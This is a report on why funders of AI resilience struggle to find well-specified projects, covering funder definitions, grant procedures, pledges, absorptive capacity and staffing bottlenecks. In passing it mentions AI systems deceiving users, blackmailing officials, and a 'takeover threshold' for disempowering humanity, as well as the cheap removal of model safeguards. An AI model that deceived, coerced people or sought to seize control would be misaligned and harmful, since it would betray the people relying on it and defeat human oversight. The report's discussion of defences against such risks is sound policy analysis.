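# Why AI resilience funders struggle to find well-specified projects

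## What is AI resilience, and how does a grant for it come about?

AI resilience is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harms linked to artificial intelligence. Most of the work takes place outside the AI models, in the software that hospitals and power companies run, at firms that make DNA to order, and in ministries and emergency services. This work assumes that some dangerous uses and failures will get past developers' safeguards, and that the damage will then depend on how well prepared everyone else is. Since late 2025, donors have pledged billions of dollars to it, but funders and their advisers report that too few plans, founders and organisations are ready to receive the money. How far they are right depends partly on how "resilience project" and "ready" are defined.

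### What the work looks like

For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a cyber defence project named TRACTOR to translate code from C into Rust. Much older software is written in C, a programming language that lets a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers exploit such faults, and AI agents can now find them, including ones that nobody had noticed. Rust's compiler rejects most faults of this kind, so the translation should close off a whole class of attack, whichever AI model an attacker uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, lists TRACTOR among current efforts to build resilience.

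In biosecurity, a standard example is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier with a screening system compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Someone who got the design of a pathogen from a chatbot would still need the DNA, and the supplier could refuse to make it.

Incident response is what people do once something has gone wrong. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, CNAS will study how the US government could see more of what frontier developers are doing, recognise early "warning shots" from AI systems, and work with companies to contain an incident. CNAS will produce recommendations for policymakers,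 so this grant addresses harm less directly than a screening system does.

None of these projects changes an AI model. Model-centric research changes or studies the model itself, including how it behaves, how developers train and test it, and what goes on inside it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to explain the difference to applicants when it opened a grants programme in 2024. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, published by AISI, uses AI-generated misinformation as an example. The programme covers projects that help people trust legitimate digital content even while AI output stays unreliable, but not projects that fine-tune a model (train it further) to make its answers more factual. The same hazard can lead to both kinds of work. AISI tests whether a model can support a cyberattack, and its systemic safety work looks at how vulnerable critical infrastructure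 is to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contains an early academic statement of this distinction. It breaks the path from an AI system to its consequences into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and the harm has a wider impact. It uses "capability-modifying" for measures that act on the first two steps and "adaptation" for measures that act later, taking the capability and its spread as given.

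Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make it harder to obtain staff names and contact details, which is avoidance. It can train employees to recognise such messages and limit access to sensitive files, which is defence. It can also plant false documents on its servers so that whatever the criminal steals sells for less, which they class as remedy. They define resilience more broadly, as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked.

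The argument for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of building a given AI capability. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build or copy a capability, controls on developers cover less of the risk. Safeguards inside a model can also fail, and small teams with access to the model's weights can remove them cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues still want those safeguards alongside adaptation, and compare the combination to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

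Many defensive tools used for adaptation work equally well for attackers. For example, software that finds security holes helps whoever runs it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that well-intentioned resilience research may make some risks worse. Even so, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

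### Where funders draw the line

Funders agree on the core examples of AI resilience but disagree about much of what else counts. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in the company OpenAI, has the broadest definition in one respect, because it includes the safety of AI models themselves. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of the programme's four initial areas, alongside bio-resilience, cyber-resilience, and AI's impact on young people. The programme can therefore fund alignment research, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, which most other definitions of resilience leave out. Zaremba argues that society needs many layers of protection, as it did for fire and electricity, and that model safety is one of them.

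AISI uses the label "systemic AI safety" rather than "resilience" to cover risks of AI deployment that go beyond the capabilities of individual models. This excludes most model research, but AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) describes the scope as deliberately broad, including critical national infrastructure, education, media, law and health.

Founders Pledge uses the term much more narrowly, for the last of three defensive layers. Prevention lowers the chance that anyone deploys a dangerous AI system, response lowers the chance that a local catastrophe becomes a global one, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) had earlier set out the same three layers for extinction risks of every kind. Applying them to AI leads Founders Pledge to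 favour whatever raises the "takeover threshold", the level of capability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. Its list includes emergency shutdown mechanisms and training to help key officials resist blackmail by an AI system. The categories overlap even in Founders Pledge's own use of them. It files the CNAS grant under resilience, but that grant is largely about spotting and containing incidents, which sounds more like response.

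Other documents count prevention as part of resilience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb or recover from a shock, or adapt afterwards, and "resist" includes making the shock less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats incident response and resilience under one heading, with public AI literacy among the goals. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes an older dispute over whether resilience means coping, which preserves a system as it was, or transformation, which may mean giving up the old system. For example, a bank copes with a wave of voice-cloning fraud by restoring its telephone service, and adapts by no longer accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

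Below is how four possible projects would fare, inferred from what each funder has published. A programme officer might decide differently on a particular application.

| Project | OpenAI Foundation, per Zaremba | AISI | Founders Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Yes, bio-resilience | Yes, biosecurity | Yes, if it closes a gap an AI system could exploit |
| Independent tests of whether a model deceives users | Yes, AI model safety | No, model-focused | No, prevention |
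| Research on chatbots and child development | Yes, young people | Probably, under education | No |
| Retraining for workers whom AI displaces | On the agenda, but in a separate programme | Yes, labour market | No |

Any total for "resilience funding" therefore depends on how resilience is defined. When Zaremba wrote, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants in its AI Resilience programme. That figure includes model-safety grants, which would not count if resilience meant only work outside the models. It leaves out grants from the Foundation's jobs programme, although Zaremba considers economic impacts part of AI resilience. *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further and includes company money for AI literacy and research on AI's economic effects.

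The number of projects also depends on whether the definition includes model safety, so the definition affects how scarce projects appear. A funder that includes model safety can draw on a research field with established laboratories and people who know how to write a proposal. If the same funder excluded model safety, it might receive far fewer applications. This report uses the definition of AI resilience given at the outset, which excludes model-centric research.

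### From first contact to final report

Grant-making procedures vary less than definitions of AI resilience do. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and one of the largest funders of AI safety work, has published its steps in unusual detail. The times below come from its recent open call for AI governance projects. Governance is a neighbouring field, but nothing in the procedure is specific to it.

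A grant begins when a funder either issues an open call or contacts a person or organisation directly. In an open call, usually a request for proposals (RFP), the funder says what it wants to support and invites anyone eligible to apply. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* states that its team finds most grantees through direct contact and runs open calls only occasionally.

Applicants to a call often start with an expression of interest, a short form that the funder uses to decide who should write a full proposal. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, suggested spending no more than an hour on this form and promised a reply within about three weeks. Most applicants rejected at this stage would get no feedback. Those who passed would typically write a full proposal, which Coefficient expected to take two to six hours. Both estimates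 assume that the applicant has already worked out the project, and they leave out the months that someone may have spent finding a problem and designing a response to it.

Next, a grant investigator asks what exactly the applicant would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use larger or smaller amounts. Coefficient Giving estimates that the investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year commitments. The investigator may also change the proposal by asking for a narrower focus or adding money for another member of staff.

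The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who usually decide within a week or two. A separate funding entity handles formal approval and legal checks, but senior staff have in effect already made the decision, since over 99.5% of the grants they conditionally approve are paid. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for a US non-profit and 76 for a university abroad. For a simple grant to a US non-profit that enters through an open call, these figures add up to roughly three to six months. A government can move at a similar pace when it fixes the dates in advance. AISI's 2024 call for *Systemic Safety Grants* allowed sixteen weeks from its opening to the first day of funded work.

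By default, Coefficient doesn't ask grantees for formal written reports unless the law requires them, as it may for grants to individuals or for lobbying. Instead, the investigator checks in, often every six months, to ask about progress and problems. A grantee who wants more money when the grant ends goes through another investigation, which includes a review of what the first grant achieved.

### Who thinks of the project?

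In responsive grantmaking, the funder chooses among the applications it receives. In funder-initiated grantmaking, the funder identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits someone to run it. Many people in AI safety call these passive and active grantmaking, and Founders Pledge describes its CNAS grant as part of an active effort. The two can overlap, as when a funder calls a researcher to ask what she would do with more money and she proposes the project.

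*What's wrong with grantmaking*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI safety funding in general, describes the weaknesses of both responsive and funder-initiated grantmaking. It argues that an ordinary application combines three jobs: working out what the field needs, turning that need into a fundable plan, and finding someone to carry it out. Responsive grantmaking asks every applicant to do all three, though a person who is good at spotting gaps may be a poor manager, and the reverse is just as common. Funder-initiated grantmaking moves the first two jobs to the grantmaker, who is already short of time and can recruit only from people within reach. It can also be embarrassing when a grantmaker persuades someone to apply, finds during the evaluation that they are a bad fit, and has to reject them.

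Nevertheless, when Coefficient closed its governance call, it announced that its staff would spend more time finding and addressing critical gaps themselves and less time on that call.

### "Fundable" and "well-specified"

People who say that a field lacks fundable projects can mean different things, so the terms need defining. A project is well-specified when a document describes the problem, the steps of a solution, the cost, the kind of people required, and some way to tell whether the project succeeded. It becomes fundable when a capable person or organisation is also ready to lead it. A funder may still turn down a fundable project because something else looks better.

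One of AISI's sample problem statements describes a problem carefully but is still far from a project. It concerns how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI models for legal and medical information. It lists what public bodies lack (data on use, agreed measures of appropriate reliance, and scenarios of what might go wrong) and explains why existing research does not fill the gap. To turn it into a project, someone would have to pick a setting (perhaps a group of hospitals willing to share usage records), choose a measure of over-reliance, estimate the cost of staff and data access, specify what result would lead the hospitals to change their practice, and find someone who wants to do the work.

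Coefficient Giving's criteria for its governance call are much the same. The applicant needs a theory of change, meaning a plausible account of how the project's activities would reduce risk, and a budget that fits those activities. Staff also consider the applicant's record and judgement, and whether the applicant has identified the main ways the project could fail. For research, Coefficient wants a realistic scope, which usually involves a specific audience, clear questions and some examples of related questions the project won't address.

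A well-defined plan can partly make up for a thin track record. Coefficient was open to research leads without a track record if the project was "particularly well-scoped and promising". It generally discouraged new organisations with several broad aims from applying, but would consider a new organisation for a single, well-defined project. For a first grant, it preferred to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years.

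## How much money is on offer, and how fast could organisations use it?

The largest sum on offer is $25 billion, which the OpenAI Foundation pledged in October 2025 for AI resilience and curing diseases combined. The Foundation does not hold that money in cash, so to pay large grants it will have to sell or borrow against some of the shares it received when OpenAI reorganised that month. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the Foundation's chair (Taylor, 2025), valued those shares at about $130 billion, with more to come if the company reaches a certain valuation. Zaremba promises the $25 billion only "in the years ahead", without giving an end date or saying how it will be divided between the two causes.

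In a pledge of this kind, a donor publicly promises a total amount. The donor commits money when it approves a grant to a particular recipient, and pays when it transfers the money. Years can pass between the pledge and the payment. Jeff Bezos pledged $10 billion for climate work in 2020 and planned to give it all out by 2030. By autumn 2026 his Earth Fund had granted about $2.4 billion, according to International Business Times' *Jeff Bezos Gave Away $629 Million in Amazon Stock in 2026* (2026). To meet its deadline, the fund would have to grant more than three times as much in the next four years as it did in the first six.

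### What donors have promised and what they have paid

The OpenAI Foundation's nearer target is to invest at least $1 billion within a year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Taylor announced it in March 2026 in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. The $1 billion includes the first part of the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some money twice. The deadline is loose, because in June Zaremba was still describing the $1 billion as a plan for "the next year".

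The new target is about 130 times what the Foundation paid out in 2024. It paid out about $7.6 million that year, according to Observer, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

In June, Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation would soon name the recipients of the $130 million or more in resilience grants that it was finalising. By 5 November, the Foundation had not announced any of these grants on its news page, where the ten latest items covered topics such as health data, forecasts for small farmers and help for cities. The public therefore can't yet see how much of the $130 million went to work outside AI models, or what the recipients agreed to do.

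The Foundation has been more open about its health funding. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some of the recipients. One of them, OpenADMET, will create open data and run blinded competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug and where the drug goes next.

The missing list of grants is weak evidence that resilience projects are scarce. The OpenAI Foundation may have signed and paid the grants without publicising them, and some biosecurity groups may prefer to avoid attention. The Foundation was also short of staff. In March it was looking for an executive director, and in August it published a post headed *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*.

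Grants in the other programmes are easier to trace. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, the $125 million for health data in September, and $50 million for community non-profits in October. With the unnamed resilience grants, these grants total about $405 million towards the $1 billion. The Foundation has also promised $250 million to help workers and economies adapt to AI, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, and intends to run some of that programme itself.

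Coefficient Giving expects to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. This covers all its AI work, including a great deal of model-centric research, and the share for resilience is unclear. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate in 2023 at $9–15 billion, about 20 times what all donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies donors gave the whole field $450–750 million in 2024, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to give in 2026.

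Shareholders in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, are another possible source of money. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company keeps what investors pay for new shares, so donations would come from the stakes that founders, staff and early investors already held. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions. At the first day's closing price, every 1% of the company that shareholders give away is worth about $17.5 billion. But staff usually can't sell for some months after a listing, and many of these donors may prefer other causes.

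| Money | Amount | Stage | For AI resilience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, health and resilience | $25 billion | Pledge, no end date | In part |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | At least $1 billion | Plan for one year, overlaps with the $25 billion | In part |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience programme | More than $130 million | Near commitment in June 2026, recipients not announced by 5 November | Yes, but includes model safety |
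| Coefficient Giving, AI grants | About $1 billion | Expected in 2026 | In part |
| Anthropic shareholders | Unknown | Personal pledges, mostly in shares | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, community non-profits | $50 million | Grants to 163 named recipients | No |

### What $130 million would ask of people

A funder who wanted to spend $130 million on resilience could make 520 grants of $250,000 or 65 grants of $2 million. If employing a professional for a year costs $200,000, including overheads, either plan pays for 650 years of work. The smaller grants need more people to lead projects, because each pays for one person and a little help for a year, whereas a $2 million grant pays for a team of five for two years.

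The table below also assumes that an investigator works 1,600 hours a year and spends 40 hours on a small grant and 100 on a large one. Each applicant is assumed to spend 20 hours, which is Coefficient Giving's estimate for its own investigations.

| | 520 grants of $250,000 | 65 grants of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Project leads | 520 | 65 |
| Work that each grant buys | 1.25 person-years | 10 person-years |
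| Investigators' time | 20,800 hours, or 13 staff for a year | 6,500 hours, or 4 staff for a year |
| Applicants' time | 10,400 hours | 1,300 hours |

These figures leave out the time spent on unsuccessful applications. If the funder rejected half of the applications it investigated, the hours in the table would double. The funder would also have to screen applications to decide which to investigate. The OpenAI Foundation's first fund for community non-profits drew about 14 applicants for every grant. At that rate, 520 grants would mean some 7,500 applications, and screening each for half an hour would occupy more than two people for a year.

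Large grants are much cheaper to administer, which is one reason big donors like them. But a lead with $2 million has to hire and manage four other people, which not every good researcher can do. The 65 leads would be looking for 260 colleagues at about the same time, many with similar skills. A bad choice of lead would also cost the funder eight times as much.

Finding enough projects gets harder at the scale of the pledge. If half of the $25 billion went to resilience over ten years, the Foundation would have to give out $1.25 billion a year, or 625 grants of $2 million.

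### Absorptive capacity

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of money it can use in a given time before extra money does much less good. The term is best known from research on firms, where it concerns knowledge. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially, and argued that this depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, a company needs its own chemists to read a rival's chemical patent and see what to do with it, even if the patent is free to use. A firm's research therefore produces inventions and also keeps the firm able to use other people's. A firm that stays out of a field too long may be unable to recognise the useful advances it has missed.

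Development economists have applied the phrase "absorptive capacity" to money since at least the 1960s. A donor can pay for a hundred rural clinics in one year, but the health ministry may not have enough nurses to staff them or enough officials to supervise the builders. The first forty clinics may all be equally useful, while some of the last ones may stand empty.

Economists have tried to find the point at which this happens by comparing countries. They often model economic growth as *bA − cA²* plus other influences, where *A* is aid as a share of national income. An extra unit of aid then adds *b − 2cA* to growth, which shrinks as aid rises and reaches zero when *A* equals *b/2c*. Estimates of that point have ranged from about 15% to 45% of national income, which is too wide a range to plan with. The method can also make aid look less useful than it was, because donors often send more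 to countries that are already in trouble.

Studies of how aid goes wrong are more helpful here. Roodman (2006), in *Aid Project Proliferation and Absorptive Capacity*, modelled a government that has to attend meetings and write reports for each donor project, whatever its size. As aid grows, this work takes up more of its officials' time. Past a certain point the government ought to drop some projects, but it may keep them because officials benefit from them, and then extra aid does far less good. If donors fund fewer, larger projects, the government can take on more aid before it reaches that point. Knack and Rahman (2007), in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, looked at donors who hire a government's best officials to run the donors' projects, which gives each project a capable manager but weakens the ministry. They found that the quality of the civil service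 tended to decline more in countries where many donors each had a small share of the aid.

Something similar can happen in a small non-profit. Take a biosecurity group with eight staff whose director reads everything they produce. With another $400,000 a year it can hire two more people and carry on in much the same way, but with another $4 million it has to hire twenty. The existing staff spend months interviewing and training, the director no longer sees most of the work, and someone who may never have wanted to manage has to become a manager. The group's output could easily fall in the first year. If ten such groups get the money at the same time and few engineers understand indoor air cleaning, the groups will bid for the same people, and part of the money will go on higher pay for work that would have happened anyway.

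An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it could spend productively beyond what it already expects to receive. Adding up the room for more funding of ten groups may overstate the field's absorptive capacity, because all ten may be counting on hiring the same people.

Besides staffing, reluctance to rely on one donor limits how much money organisations can accept. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A group that caps each donor at half its budget has to raise a million elsewhere for every million it accepts from one donor. Organisations that test or criticise OpenAI's products have another reason to refuse money from a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares.

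The field's capacity to use money can grow, though, and donors can pay for that growth too. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, whose online AI safety courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, a research training programme. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. These programmes show that a field can train new people within a few years. But resilience also needs people such as hospital IT managers and ventilation engineers, who are unlikely to come through an AI safety course.

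### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. The NIH had no trouble finding projects. Researchers submitted about 24,000 applications for research project grants in 1998 and about 35,000 in 2003, and the NIH funded roughly 30% of applications throughout the period.

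From 2004, after the doubling ended, the budget barely grew and inflation reduced what it could buy. Applications kept rising, reaching nearly 46,000 in 2006, and the success rate fell to about 20%. Scientists who had entered the field because money was plentiful had a worse chance of getting a grant than applicants had before the doubling.

Universities had responded to the boom by building laboratories and hiring researchers whose salaries depended on future grants. Those researchers took on doctoral students and postdocs, who after a few years applied for grants of their own. The NIH was also still paying for grants it had already awarded. A four-year grant awarded in 2003 takes money from the budgets of 2004, 2005 and 2006, so once the total budget stops growing, less is left for new applicants.

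Freeman and Van Reenen (2008), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, blamed the speed of the increase and the sudden stop, and argued for steadier growth. They worried most about young researchers, who had the least to fall back on. The extra research may still have been valuable. The NIH made about 10,400 new project awards in 2003, up from 7,500 in 1998, and a success rate measures competition for money rather than the value of the science.

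The NIH is an imperfect comparison for resilience because it started with thousands of working laboratories and many applicants who already knew how to write a proposal. A resilience funder may well run into difficulty earlier, while the money is still rising. But the danger that comes after the money stops rising applies too. Someone who leaves a secure job to start a resilience organisation in 2027 will want to know whether there will be money in 2030, and donors whose wealth is in AI shares can't be sure themselves.

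### Fifty million dollars for 163 non-profits

The OpenAI Foundation has shown it can place money quickly through its People-First AI Fund, which supports American community organisations that want to explore AI. According to OpenAI's *People-First AI Fund*, applications for the first round closed on 8 October 2025 and grants were due to be paid by the end of the year. More than 3,000 non-profits applied, and 208 received a total of $40.5 million, an average of about $195,000 each. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board decided which to fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

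OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced a larger second round of $50 million for 163 organisations, an average of about $307,000 each. One recipient, Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, gives free legal help in a Californian county and is trying out AI tools for taking on new clients and helping people in several languages. Another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, wants to make its concert archive searchable. Some of the money went to groups that support other organisations, such as the Colorado News Collaborative, which works with 200 local news organisations.

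The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't even have to use AI. Nobody had to found an organisation or recruit a leader first. In the first round, applicants also needed an annual budget of between $500,000 and $10 million. The average grant was 2% of a year's spending for a group at the top of that range, and even at the bottom it was 39%. An organisation of that size already has a payroll and an accountant, so it can probably use the money within months.

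So existing organisations can take in $50 million quickly if the donor lets them choose how to spend it. It is too early to know whether they used the money from the 2026 round well. The fund also had an easier job than a resilience programme has, because almost any community group curious about AI could fit its aims. If a funder gave a rural hospital an unrestricted $300,000 in the hope of better cyber defence, the hospital might reasonably spend it on nurses. A funder that wants old software replaced has to say so, and someone has to work out which systems to replace, in what order and at what cost.

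Unrestricted money could still do a lot at organisations whose whole purpose is resilience, such as a non-profit that maintains security software or one that screens DNA orders, because donors can rely on them to spend it on resilience. How much it could achieve depends on how many such organisations exist and how much more money each could use.

### Whether to give fast or slowly

People who want donors to hurry argue that money can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028. Governments are settling their AI policies now, and a new organisation needs years to earn officials' trust. People whom donors want at work in 2028 also have to start training soon. The danger may also arrive before later grants can take effect. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which biology experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high by 2028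 if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tests. Models reached some of those abilities within months of the survey.

Coefficient Giving also wrote in 2025 that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. If that is right, good opportunities were going unfunded. However, Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, and its estimate covers AI safety and security in general rather than resilience in particular. Some of the opportunities were also open for reasons other than neglect. For example, Good Ventures was a poor fit as a funder for some conservative groups.

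Some non-profit leaders have complained that the OpenAI Foundation is giving money away too slowly for its wealth. Don Howard, who runs a large Californian foundation, called its first People-First grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for such a rich donor, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

Those who urge caution worry that grantmakers judge projects less well when they have to give out a lot of money quickly. Busy grantmakers rely on polished proposals and familiar names. Donors copy one another, so a few groups receive more than they can use while more unusual ideas get nothing. Founders spend their weeks talking to funders. Once a donor has announced a total, it can end up approving a grant it would have turned down a year earlier, just because it feels it should do something. Few funders later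 write up what failed.

A simple example shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose a donor can either give now or invest the money and give in three years. The investment would grow by 20%, but there is a 30% chance that by then it will be too late for the money to matter. Each dollar held back is then worth 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 of a dollar given today, so waiting makes sense only if the field will by then do at least 19% more good with each dollar. If there were no chance of being too late, waiting would break even if the field did 17% less good with each dollar.

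Organisations may get better at using money mainly because early donors pay them to hire, train and make mistakes. If so, a 19% improvement in three years, which sounds easy for a young field, won't happen if everyone waits. I think this is the strongest argument for giving early, at least for modest grants that help existing groups grow or let someone test an idea. It is a much weaker argument for giving a new team $10 million in its first year.

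A donor can also commit money up front and pay it in stages. It might commit $2 million over three years, pay $400,000 at once, and release the rest as the team fills its main posts and finishes its first piece of work. The founder would know the money was there, and the donor could stop early if things went badly. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as a finished piece of work, which is easier for a software tool than for a study of how a government would handle an AI emergency.

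## What do funders say is missing?

Funders mostly complain about a shortage of people, both to start and lead projects and to judge which ones deserve money. Fewer report a shortage of ideas. But most of their public statements are about AI safety as a whole, which includes much research on models. The few about resilience come largely from organisations that were looking for money or applicants at the time.

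### Ideas, plans and organisations

The clearest report that funders want ideas comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that collects plans for preparing the world for advanced AI. In January 2026 it said that philanthropies and government officials were asking it where new money should go, and it listed the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion among the sums on offer. IFP did not name the philanthropies, and it was advertising its own call for ideas. But Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, sits on the panel that advises IFP on these plans, so at least one big resilience funder seems to want more of them. An outside commentator went further in Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, and had the impression that nobody has a concrete idea of how to use so much money well.

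In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, however, Hazell (2026) wrote that during two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, he saw a regular stream of promising ideas that nobody had time to explore. He thought the field could one day run short of money or ideas, but was far from that point.

These accounts are compatible if there are many ideas but few worked-out plans. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety initiatives, refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns". People know about these problems, but nobody has taken them on.

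Funders may be partly responsible for the lack of plans. Based on conversations with grantmakers at major funders, *What's wrong with grantmaking* reports that these funders don't seem to have a written overall strategy to judge proposals against. Without one, applicants have to guess what funders would consider important. People who understand what the field needs could guess well, but they tend to have senior jobs already and rarely want to leave them.

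Biosecurity makes up a large part of resilience, and Coefficient's biosecurity team expected to give more than $100 million in the year of its open call, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*. The call says that people with exciting proposals are "often too slow to ask for funding" and urges them to send a quick expression of interest even if they are unsure they have thought the project through. If the team is right, some good biosecurity projects exist but reach funders late, and a funder could find more of them just by advertising.

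The most direct statement about a lack of resilience organisations comes second-hand from Evan Miyazono, who founded Atlas Computing, a non-profit that wants to build organisations for AI resilience. In *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026), he wrote that many grantmakers lament the lack of organisations with the right knowledge, skills, contacts and approach to solve the most important problems. He did not say who the grantmakers were or how many he had spoken to. He also had a reason to stress the gap, because he was raising money to fill it by designing projects first and then recruiting people to run them. However, he was probably hearing funders' complaints directly, since he had presented at a private workshop on resilience in January and was showing funders a draft budget.

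The fullest statement from a funder about what is missing concerns a shortage of grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username lukeprog (2026). A few months later, the head of all Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking made a similar complaint in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

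| Who | When | About | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | January 2026 | Science, security and institutions as AI advances | Good ideas, and teams ready to act on them |
| Miyazono | February 2026 | AI resilience | Suitable organisations |
| Hazell | March 2026 | AI safety | Grantmakers |
| Muehlhauser | May 2026 | AI safety | Grantmakers, founders, and good applications for some gaps |
| Coefficient's biosecurity call | 2026 | Biosecurity | Applicants who ask early enough |
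| Coefficient Giving | After August 2026 | AI safety and biosecurity | Its own staff time, and people to work on promising projects |

### Muehlhauser's case for more grantmakers

Muehlhauser says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. He made the estimate in 20 minutes and had little confidence in it.

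Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Coefficient's AI teams recruit founders for new organisations, as well as judging applications and renewing grants. Muehlhauser's team had moved towards creating organisations because many critical gaps remained and it had received no good applications to fill them. Creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar, so the team closed its open call on AI governance. Muehlhauser would have liked enough staff to create organisations and keep the call open.

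He acknowledged founders were scarce too, but thought more grantmakers would help with that, because a grantmaker with more time can search more widely and much of Coefficient's success in starting organisations had come from people outside its immediate networks. His team also advertised in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* for specialist recruiters who would help grantmakers find founders.

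The May post was also a job advertisement, so Muehlhauser had good reason to make the work sound important. The $30 million is the amount a new grantmaker would handle, and their actual impact could be much smaller. If a colleague would have approved half of those grants six months later, the new grantmaker only made that half happen sooner.

Hazell's experience supports the claim that Coefficient was short of staff. He regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough for a grant get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient thus seems to have received more promising proposals than it could properly evaluate, but still too few for the gaps it cared about most, which is possible because applicants don't necessarily propose what a funder most wants.

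### The argument under the post

In reply to Muehlhauser, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, named five organisations that he said could absorb an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The first three study or test AI models, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick proof of concept.

Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him. They spend a month or two reviewing applicants and then move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and underfunded. He argued that either this works and Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it is too hard to do well in that time and SFF is probably doing harm and ought to stop.

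Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient, or have a use for more money that is worthwhile but less valuable than Coefficient's other options. It may have only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. He sometimes had information about SFF's grantees that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same decisions. His new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on creating organisations, which needs more time and background knowledge than judging applications. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, mostly within the previous year.

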